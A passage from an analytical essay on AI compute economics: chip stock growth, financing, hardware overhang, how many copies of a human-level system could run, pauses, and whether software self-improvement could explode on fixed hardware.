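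Demand for these chips makes it expensive to set them aside. Bogaart and colleagues report that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and GPU rental prices rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concludes that compute still falls short of demand despite record spending. At $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, close to Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, 90 days on Colossus 2 would cost about $6.4 billion. The same period on all the world's chips would cost more than $170 billion, assuming that one customer trying to rent them all didn't push up the price.

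Any run much larger than Colossus 2 would have to span several sites. The five largest sites hold only about 12 percent of the compute now running. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, so a run can be split, but the sites have to keep averaging their proposed changes to the model. For a model with 10 trillion 16-bit parameters, the size of the larger model Musk described in April, each exchange involves 20 terabytes. A generous hypothetical link of 10 terabits a second would take 16 seconds to carry that much data. The sites would have to exchange results less often, compress them or pay for faster links. They would also have to combine Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei chips, which need different software.

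The developer would need much more training data too. DeepMind's Chinchilla used 20 tokens for each parameter. If a developer keeps that ratio, then the relation C = 6 × N × D gives

D = √(20 × C ÷ 6).

A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would need about 66 trillion tokens, and a run on all of Colossus 2 would need about 170 trillion. A run on all the world's chips would need about 900 trillion, 60 times what DeepSeek-V3 trained on. The developer could repeat text, generate more with other models, or spend the compute on reinforcement learning, but nobody has shown how well any of these works at such a scale.

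This uncertainty is a reason not to try a leap. A method that works in a small run may fail in a large one, and developers usually find out by increasing the size in steps. A company that skipped the steps would risk billions of dollars and three months of its chips' time on methods it had never tested near that size.

### Building the chips first

A training run a thousand times as large as those of early 2026 would need about 200 million H100-equivalents, five times as many as are running worldwide. At Colossus 2's cost of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and power equipment, they would cost about $6.4 trillion. They would also need around 170 gigawatts of power.

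That is close to all the AI data centre capacity the United States may build in the next six years, so a thousandfold leap would mean using almost all of it to train one model. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the country will complete 183 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2032. Together with work on later projects, this would cost $10.3 trillion, or an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year, which is a larger share than the canal, railway or electricity booms took.

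Nobody could buy the chips quickly either. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them for Nvidia, produced only 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Fast memory could run short too, as Google's use of an older type in the TPU 8t suggests.

A company can make a smaller leap by building a large data center, but construction takes time and is hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, workers began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025. The first 110,000 Nvidia GB200s came online that October, a second group of similar size in April 2026, and another 220,000 chips by June. The site then had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, less than 16 months after work began. SpaceXAI saved time by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. Anyone with access to satellite images could see the turbines and cooling equipment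 arrive.

Other companies are building at a similar pace, so no single site is likely to get far ahead of the trend. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calculated that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if the trend in training runs held. If construction goes to plan, the largest site should reach 2 million in October 2027 and 3.5 million that November.

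### Would anyone pay for it?

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that investors would not pay for a sudden thousandfold increase in compute even if they expected AI to be extremely valuable. Returns are uncertain, so investors have good reason to pay for a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and decide about the next one. In GATE, an economic model, the best amount to invest in AI immediately is $25 trillion, a result Epoch AI considers dubious. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

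Lenders have since been more willing to take risks than that argument suggests. Anthropic announced a $50 billion buildout in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout, including $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. Broadcom agreed to cover losses on most of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5 percent interest instead of the 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt.

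But the lenders will release the $34.5 billion in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. This kind of financing funds rapid growth but doesn't give anyone $35 billion to spend on one sudden jump. The large technology companies also have less cash to spare than before. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) will exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, be more than their combined operating cash flow.

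### Mergers, deals and governments

Companies can rent existing chips much faster than they can build data centres. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A developer that wanted to surprise its rivals would do better to rent than to build, partly because satellite images show new buildings but not who is using the chips inside them.

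A merger of the leading developers would add less than a year's worth of growth in training compute. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 3.5 times what OpenAI had alone, and training runs grow by that factor in about nine months. The merged company would also still need some of that compute to serve all five developers' customers.

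The owners of the chips could go further. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But they rent much of it out under contracts and compete with one another.

A government could in principle order companies to pool their chips, and the United States has by far the most. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. If the present stock is divided in the same proportions, the United States has about 29 million H100-equivalents and China has about 4 million. Using 8-bit numbers, the chips in the United States could do a training run worth about three years of growth, and those in China could do one worth almost two.

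China would find this harder because its sites are smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. In 90 days, Horinger alone could complete a training run only about half as large as the flagship runs of early 2026.

A state project would not have to take every chip. With compute growing 5 times a year, halving the number of chips removes only about five months of growth, so half of the American stock would still provide more than two and a half years of growth. Such a project is the most plausible way to produce a leap of that size, but it would take an emergency to persuade a government to interrupt the services of its largest companies. Epoch AI mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as a way to shorten construction times through heavy spending in advance, but adds that there is little evidence on how much time this would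 save.

### Why the stock must grow more slowly

A slowdown now looks more likely than a leap. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, while additions to it have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These two rates can't both last. The stock's growth in any year is

1 + (additions during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year).

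Starting from the figures for 2025 and letting additions grow 2.5-fold a year gives:

| Year | Added (million H100-equivalents) | Stock at year end (millions) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6-fold |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5-fold |

The stock of chips grows faster than the additions to it at first because it starts out small compared with them. After a few years, almost all of the stock is recent chips, with 60 percent always less than a year old, and it can then grow only as fast as the additions do. Li's estimate that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a recent year fits this pattern.

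The 2.5-fold annual growth rate is uncertain. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived just after the first ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips reach customers. Spending by the big cloud companies has grown about 70 percent a year and chips' performance per dollar about 49 percent, which multiply to about 2.5-fold growth. Spending would have to more than double every year to bring growth back to 3.3-fold.

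### Why training runs can't outgrow the stock forever

If the largest training run keeps doubling its share of the world's chips every year, it will eventually need all of them. The guess for early 2026 corresponds to 200,000 H100s, about 1 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents running at the time. At that rate, the largest run would reach 100 percent by late 2032. If the biggest developer controls a third of the world's chips and can spare half of them for one run, it would reach its limit, a sixth of the total, in 2030. Longer runs wouldn't help much, because runs are already close to the length beyond which developers would do better to wait and start with better chips.

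The largest possible leap is also shrinking. In early 2026, a developer with all the world's chips could have done a training run about 100 times the usual size. If training runs keep to the trend, that factor will halve every year, falling to about six by 2030. A leap would therefore have to come soon, before ordinary growth uses up the spare capacity.

AI developers have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. For illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's compute and that their share grows by a third each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year and the two companies' compute grew fourfold, they would have all of it in less than three and a half years.

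Training runs could keep growing fourfold a year after that only if the world's spending on AI chips and data centres more than doubled each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. OpenAI's plans already imply a mild slowdown. The company forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, which Epoch AI reads as growth of about 2.5-fold a year, after two years in which capacity tripled annually.

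### Do longer lead times slow growth?

Epoch AI's 2025 essay also gives a reason to expect a slowdown even if money stays plentiful. The larger an investment in compute, the longer it takes to produce anything, because each new scale requires slower kinds of construction:

| Investment in compute | Slowest step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
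| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. If investors wait to see what one system earns before they pay for the next, each wait is longer than the last, and growth slows. OpenAI's compute was worth more than $15 billion in 2025, and its spending on compute had grown about 2.2-fold in a year. On that trend, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

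The size of this effect is very uncertain. Elsewhere in the essay, Epoch AI assumes an extra delay of eight months for each tenfold increase but says four months is plausible. The argument also applies to a company's whole stock of chips, not directly to its largest run. Epoch AI thought developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving a bigger share of their chips to training.

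Companies have so far built faster than the table suggests. SpaceXAI put about $36 billion of equipment and buildings into Colossus 2 in less than 16 months, when a site that expensive should have taken two or three years. The essay's forecast date for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana was late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects that the site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 total. The slowest step, building a new chip factory, remains untested because no single developer's computers have yet required one.

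Investors have also been willing to commit money before seeing returns from the previous step, as they did for Anthropic. If they keep doing this, long lead times delay each data centre but don't reduce how often new ones open, just as a long production line can still turn out a car every minute. Growth slows only when investors lose confidence or chipmakers can't expand fast enough.

### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

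The effect on AI's abilities depends on how closely algorithmic progress is tied to compute. METR's time horizon for AI tasks has recently doubled about every 129 days while training compute grew about 5 times a year. Suppose compute growth falls to 2.5 times a year, the rate of chip sales. If algorithms slow down in step with compute, the doubling time rises in proportion:

129 × ln 5 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 227 days.

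If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute still grows 7.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold, and its doubling time rises only to about 173 days.

The longest time horizon METR can measure reliably is about 16 hours, and a working month is about 167 hours. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months at the recent pace. If compute growth halved, it would take about 19 months, or 25 if algorithmic progress slowed too. Either way, month-long tasks would be delayed by less than a year.

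A freeze in spending would matter much more. Companies would spend the same amount on chips each year, and training compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5-fold a year. If algorithmic progress slowed in step, the doubling time would be more than 500 days, and month-long tasks would be almost five years away. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, month-long tasks would be a little over two years away, about as far as in the milder slowdown with slower algorithmic progress.

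## Would a human-level system find enough chips to run in vast numbers?

If there is a hardware overhang when a developer finishes the first human-level system, a great many copies could be running almost immediately. If the hardware needed to run the system is still expensive, copies will be rare at first.

*Counting AGIs* is a forum post about how many human-level systems would exist at first. It compares having 100 million of them, each as productive as a typical American worker, to doubling the US workforce. The US had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. If each system needed so much hardware that only a few could run, the world would hardly change at first.

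### Where the idea comes from

In the 1980s and 1990s, Ray Solomonoff, Vernor Vinge and Hans Moravec each argued that computers as powerful as the brain would become cheap, and that human-level software would probably follow within about two decades. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, considered what would happen if the software took much longer. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarises why it might. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without a comparable rise in machine intelligence. Progress might therefore depend on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for a year probably couldn't match 1,000 working for ten.

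If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for extra copies, and growth will be limited by how fast they can add chips. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving while researchers search for the missing ideas, and the finished system could immediately run fast or in many copies. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would probably arrive gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late. Bostrom later gave this surplus of computing power, called hardware overhang, as one reason to expect a fast takeoff.

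Deep learning makes the distinction between these two cases less clear, because a developer may need every chip it can afford to train a human-level system and still have far more than it needs to run one copy. Even if the system arrived early, while hardware was still the limit, the developer could run many copies.

### How many copies one training run implies

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, while running the finished model takes about 2. At equal utilisation, the chips that trained a model on D tokens could therefore process 3 × D tokens in the time that training took. If training lasted T seconds and each copy processes r tokens a second,

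number of copies = 3 × D ÷ (T × r).

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 trillion tokens in 90 days, or 7.8 × 10^6 seconds. Afterwards the same chips could process

3 × 10^14 ÷ (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.8 × 10^7 tokens a second,

or about 38 million. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as a rough minimum for users to find a model's speed acceptable. At that speed, the chips could run about 1.1 million copies, or agents.

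The formula doesn't include the model's size, which helps because nobody knows how large a human-level system would be. A model ten times as large needs ten times as many chips to train on the same text in the same time, and those chips can then run the same number of copies of the larger model. The number of copies does depend on the amount of training data. If developers increase parameters and data in proportion, 100 times the training compute means ten times the data, and so ten times as many copies.

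Reinforcement learning raises the ratio slightly. The model generates an attempt, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and is then trained on it, which takes about 6 more. If the developer uses every attempt, each token takes 8 FLOP per parameter in training and 2 when the model is run afterwards, so the ratio is 4 instead of 3.

The figure of 1.1 million is too high for most real work, because an agent reads far more than it writes. Epoch AI treats 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output as typical of coding agents. If the chips had to process all of that input from scratch, they could run only about 42,000 agents. But an agent mostly rereads the same files and conversation, so the chips can reuse results stored in a cache. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark of coding agents in which more than 95 percent of the input is already cached. If only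 5 percent of the input is new, the chips have to process 1,250 new tokens for every 1,000 of output, and they could run about 490,000 agents.

Memory can change the number even more than this. In the agent benchmark that Wccftech reports, one GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and one H200 ran 1.4. The outside guess for the biggest flagship models of early 2026 assumed 200,000 H100s. At the H200's rate, a cluster of that size could run about 280,000 agents. A cluster of GB300s with the same 8-bit speed would have 80,000 chips but could run 4.6 million. A human-level system might be larger than the benchmark's model, so these figures are better evidence of the difference between the chips than of the size of the first population. Still, a few hundred thousand to a few million copies from one training cluster looks like a reasonable range.

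The first copies could also run faster. Salamon (2011) argued that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware available once the software is ready may run an AI much faster than human speed. At 35 tokens a second, a model already writes roughly ten times as fast as people talk. Going much faster sharply reduces a system's total output, as in MLCommons' Rubin test. An owner who wanted the most work from a fixed number of chips would therefore run many copies at moderate speed and use the fastest ones only for tasks where each step depends on the previous one.

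### An estimate for the world's chips

One training cluster is a small part of the world's computing power. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents, each a continuously running session of a model, could run on all the AI hardware that manufacturers produce from 2025 through 2027. The estimate starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye convert these shipments into a number of GB300-equivalents and multiply by the number of agents that each can run at once.

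*The Epoch Brief* of October 8, 2026 estimates that about 30 to 170 million agents could run using the best models, including 30 to 60 million if the model is Claude Fable 5. The same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. The estimates for these two models differ by a factor of at least 30, so any forecast of how many copies of a human-level system could run depends heavily on how efficiently it runs.

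An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week. Li and Bye therefore calculate that the top-tier agents could work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and the agents running DeepSeek's model as many as 8 billion. The United States has around 100 million knowledge workers. These comparisons count only hours. Agents often work much faster than people, but the quality of their work varies, and no current model is good enough for Epoch AI to hand over most of its staff's tasks.

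The estimate is a ceiling for the end of 2027 because it rests on two further assumptions: that every chip runs agents, with none used for training or experiments, and that every chip is installed in a data centre by then, which some may not be.

A rough check suggests the estimate is not too high. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in those three years will have about as much 8-bit computing power as 50 million GB300s. Li and Bye's range for the best models would then be 0.6 to 3.3 agents per chip, far below the 57.5 in the benchmark. Large frontier models and long tasks could explain much of the difference.

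### Token supply and demand

Many of these chips may already be in heavy use. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the demand for them. It counted only Nvidia's GB200s and GB300s, 3.4 million chips that provided about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. The last column shows Epoch AI's figures divided by 35 tokens a second.

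| Tokens of input per 1,000 of output | Output tokens per second | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

Text length alone changes the result 40-fold. Coding agents often accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens in a session, so the last row is the most relevant for long projects. Even at that length, these chips could have run 14 million agents by the end of 2025 if all of them had been used for one model.

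Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch AI extrapolated from reports of how heavily engineers at Apple and staff at Meta use AI, and estimated that all software engineers who use it daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Judging by the tokens that Google and other providers process, demand has been growing about tenfold a year, while the supply for a fixed model has been growing 3.4-fold a year.

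At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year. If supply starts at 6 billion tokens a second, demand would overtake it in about five months starting from 4 billion, or in a little over three years starting from 200 million. For the longest texts, the higher estimate of demand was already eight times the supply.

Even if agent capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, as Li found, demand growing tenfold a year would outpace it by a factor of 2.2 annually. Quilici and colleagues report that long agent tasks now dominate the work AI companies' chips do for customers. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents OpenAI's own researchers use has recently doubled about every month, a pace that can't last long. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply.

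Li and Bye are less sure that the shortage will last. They calculate that AI companies would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year if they sold the output of only 20 percent of the hardware at current prices. Leading developers' revenue has grown fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than that, chips could stand idle or prices could fall.

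Prices are already falling quickly. *The Epoch Brief* reports a finding by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, for three years. If that continued over the five quarters from October 2026 to the end of 2027, the same amount of work at today's level of ability would bring in only $110 billion to $220 billion.

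The same trend limits how long a human-level system could stay rare. If the owner of the first one could afford to run only 10,000 copies, a year of such price falls would let the same budget pay for 130,000, and two years for 1.7 million. Part of the fall in prices comes from competition, so the cost of running the system might fall more slowly. But a period when only a few can afford human-level AI, the opposite of an overhang, would probably last a year or two at most, and would stretch a jump of days into a rapid climb.

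### Do busy chips count as an overhang?

If demand exceeds supply, few chips are idle. But AI Impacts' definition requires only that owners can divert the hardware, and AI chips are easy to divert. An operator switches a server from one model to another by loading new parameters. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes and would reach a GB300 in five seconds over its link to the rest of the data centre. Even if slow storage made this take a hundred times as long, the switch would take less than ten minutes.

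The owner of a human-level system would also have a strong financial reason to make the switch. At $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, a GB300 costs about $5 an hour. If it runs between 0.6 and 3.3 agents, each agent costs between $1.50 and $9 an hour, much less than a skilled professional earns in a rich country. A system that could replace such a person would be worth running even at several times the present price of chips, so its owner could outbid many of the businesses that now rent chips. A larger model would need more hardware per agent, which would narrow this advantage.

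Chips are divided among many companies, which slows this down. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had little more than a tenth of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI could immediately divert the half it uses for research without cutting off any customers. If its total reaches 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, that half would support around 0.8 to 4.6 million agents at Li and Bye's rates. To run tens of millions, the company would have to take chips from its own products or rent chips whose owners have contracts with others, which could take weeks or months.

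The present also differs from the late scenario Shulman and Sandberg imagined, in which powerful computers existed but nothing close to human level ran on them. The first human-level system would then have gone from no copies to a great many. Today's chips already run very large numbers of agents that can do days of programming work, and a new model would mostly replace older ones on the same hardware. The number of agents might hardly change, so the size of the jump would depend on how much better the new model was than the old.

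That improvement could be large in practice even if it looked small on an index. A company whose agents lack judgement needs people to check their work, which limits how many it can use. If the next model no longer needed checking, the same chips could run agents that worked unsupervised, and people's time would no longer limit their number. A gradual rise in reliability would spread this change over several models, because companies would stop checking easy tasks first. I think the chips make a sudden change possible, but whether it happens depends mostly on how evenly the remaining weaknesses disappear.

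### Would a pause build up a larger overhang?

People also use "overhang" for the computing power that would accumulate if something held AI development back. According to a comment on the AI Impacts blog, this has become more common than the older meaning, that running a trained model takes little computing power. The newer meaning is central to a dispute about whether to pause AI development. If a government banned the training of more powerful models for five years while chips kept improving, developers could start enormous training runs on the day the ban ended. AI might then improve very rapidly until it returned to its earlier trend, leaving society less time to adapt than it would have had without a pause.

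Some people who worried about AI argued for moving quickly on the grounds that if the best models always need a large share of the world's chips, no breakthrough can suddenly allow huge numbers of them to run. Sam Altman made this case for OpenAI in 2023, saying that reaching AGI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff because there would be less spare computing power.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that needs much of the world's computing power could still discover algorithms or chip designs that let a thousand smarter systems run soon afterwards. They think AI could become much more efficient, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.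 They add that if training is what requires so much hardware, the same hardware can run copies of the AI once training ends, however early that happens.

Their other objection is that building powerful systems sooner wouldn't solve the problem the extra time is for, which is that nobody knows how to make AI reliably care about what its designers intend. They add that Altman's later rush to build far more computing hardware shows the argument was an excuse. That rush undermines one of the argument's premises without refuting the argument, because moving early keeps the stock of chips small only if developers don't also speed up chip production.

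### The search for overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology while its main input kept improving. It checks several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause followed by rapid growth back to the earlier trend, and finds no good example.

The closest example was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when war turned industry to other work, and didn't rise significantly again until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and after 1958 private buyers could get them more easily. The first record-breaking jet car started two years of very rapid gains, but speeds did not quite return to the old trend and soon stopped rising again. Few people spent much money on the record, so engineers might have adopted jet engines sooner in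 a more important field.

Progress in optical cables paused and then fully recovered, but the pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation needed three simultaneous changes to work and most earlier generations had needed only one. Prohibition is a test of a real ban, since the United States outlawed alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. People drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that the cost of making drinks fell suddenly. In a discussion of the post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, someone suggested the US navy between the world wars as another possible case. The reply was that the international situation mostly determines a navy's size, and that other great powers' navies showed nothing similar.

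AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom repeal a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists stopped all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and when the ban ended a year later, strict guidelines replaced it. A ban also drives away investors and skilled workers, who may not return quickly. And if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for one of its inputs, a ban reduces the money available to improve that input. This applies much more to AI chips than to jet engines, since racing cars were never an important market for jet engines.

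Only a handful of the technologies in the several hundred graphs went through the kind of pause that could have produced an overhang. In the clearest case, the land speed record, there was partial catch-up. A reader of the AI Impacts blog also objects that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models. The search is a good reason to doubt that full catch-up is the normal result, but it is a weak guide to how much catch-up a particular AI pause would produce.

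### Limiting chips as well as training

The size of an overhang after a pause depends on how many chips are made during it. A ban on training would not stop companies from selling access to existing models, and demand for tokens is growing so fast that they could have good reason to keep buying chips. A pause that also limited chip production would prevent most of that build-up.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. It starts with the 53 million H100-equivalents that recent sales growth implies for the end of 2026. It assumes a five-year pause and ignores chips that wear out. The last column shows how many years of normal growth, at 5 times a year, developers could recover at once if they used the same share of the world's chips as before.

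| Chip sales during the pause | Growth of the stock | Growth recovered at once |
|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | About 100-fold | 2.9 years |
| Stay at the 2026 level | About 4-fold | 0.9 years |
| Stop | None | None |

Even in the first case, developers would not return to the old trend immediately, because five years on that trend would have brought a 3,000-fold increase. They could get closer by giving one training run a larger share of the chips. The first case is also generous, because annual spending on chips would have to rise about 13-fold with no new frontier models to justify it, even though chips would improve about sevenfold per dollar in that time.

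In 2010, Sandberg suggested an early version of this remedy, in which a society worried about a late breakthrough might deliberately slow Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips, though he doubted that anyone would want to. Limiting only AI chips would affect the rest of the economy less, and a regulator would have fewer factories to watch because of TSMC's central role in making those chips. But China makes some of its own chips, so one country's limits would not be enough.

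A regulator could also end a pause gradually, by raising the permitted size of training runs fivefold each year. This would spread out developers' use of the accumulated chips, but the regulator would have to keep the limit in force while companies with idle capacity lobbied against it. Neither measure would remove the chips that already exist, which could still run millions of copies of a new system, or stop people from finding better algorithms in small experiments. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall about 240-fold in five years, more than the growth in chips in the first row of the table. But much past algorithmic progress depended on larger training runs, so progress would probably slow during a pause.

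## Could AI improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips?

A developer with a human-level system could use thousands of copies to search for better algorithms for the chips it already has. AI has already made modest gains of this kind. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. When training compute grows fivefold a year, that saving is equivalent to about two days of growth. A software intelligence explosion would require such gains to build on one another faster than new ideas became harder to find.

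### When the loop speeds up

Economists have a standard formula for research that makes this condition exact. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of each FLOP, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β),

where k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, for example, the same team makes progress 24 percent more slowly each time efficiency doubles.

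Once AI does all the research, the effort depends on the efficiency. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting that into the formula makes the growth rate proportional to

A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β).

Growth accelerates only if λ/β is greater than 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. If it is less than 1, the explosion dies out because each doubling takes longer than the one before, although software keeps improving.

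Acceleration alone doesn't make a takeoff hard. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, a ratio of 1.5. Each doubling then takes 13 percent less time than the last, and a gain of five orders of magnitude, or about 17 doublings, takes roughly seven times as long as the first doubling. For the whole gain to happen within a year, the first doubling would have to take about seven and a half weeks. If software efficiency now triples every year, it doubles every 33 weeks, so AI researchers would have to start out making progress more than four times as fast as researchers do today. At Ho's estimate of a tenfold improvement a year, they would have to start out only about twice as fast.

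### Estimates of the ratio

Past progress gives a way to estimate λ/β. If software has improved at a constant rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. The ratio is then

λ/β = ln(yearly growth of efficiency) ÷ ln(yearly growth of research effort).

Suppose a developer's research staff doubles every year, its research compute quadruples, and the two contribute equally to research effort. Research effort then grows by a factor of √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.8 a year. If software efficiency grows threefold a year, the ratio is about 1.06, almost exactly at the threshold. If efficiency grows tenfold, the ratio is 2.2.

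Published estimates are just as sensitive. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho reports that they fall on both sides of 1, with very wide uncertainty. He thinks some of them should be several times higher because they assume that software improves only threefold a year. But he also thinks they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, since some innovations save more compute at larger scales. Correcting for that would lower the estimates.

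The data on research effort are poor too. Counts of published papers leave out unpublished work inside companies and ideas borrowed from other branches of AI. Counts of a company's own staff and chips leave out what it learns from universities. For software progress, researchers have only an average rate over many years, which can't show whether returns are rising or falling.

An even larger problem is that the condition λ/β > 1 assumes that research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. In the example above, half of the research effort was compute for experiments, which wouldn't grow on a fixed stock of chips. Halving the ratios gives 0.53 for threefold software growth and 1.1 for tenfold growth. If labour counted for only a third of research effort, the ratios would be about 0.3 and 0.7, so neither would produce an explosion.

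### The compute objection

Researchers need to run experiments to find out which ideas work, so a million AI systems doing research on the chips that now serve a few thousand people might spend most of their time waiting for results. Davidson sets out this objection, which he considers one of the strongest, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

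The usual way to express the objection is a CES production function, which economists use to describe how two inputs combine (CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution). If K is research compute, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and Y is the pace of software progress, then

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight α gives the relative importance of compute, and ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, like cooks and ovens, so adding only one of them eventually stops helping.

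Set K = 1 and α = 0.5, and let L grow without limit. For a negative ρ, the term L^ρ shrinks to nothing, which leaves

maximum Y = 0.5^(1/ρ).

With ρ = −0.2, the maximum is 2^5 = 32. With ρ = −0.4, it is 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7. So an unlimited supply of researchers, however capable, could make progress 32 times as fast as today in the first case and 5.7 times in the second. The formula also gives the speed-up from a limited increase in labour:

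| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 4.9 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 24 times | 5.6 times |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 times | 5.7 times |

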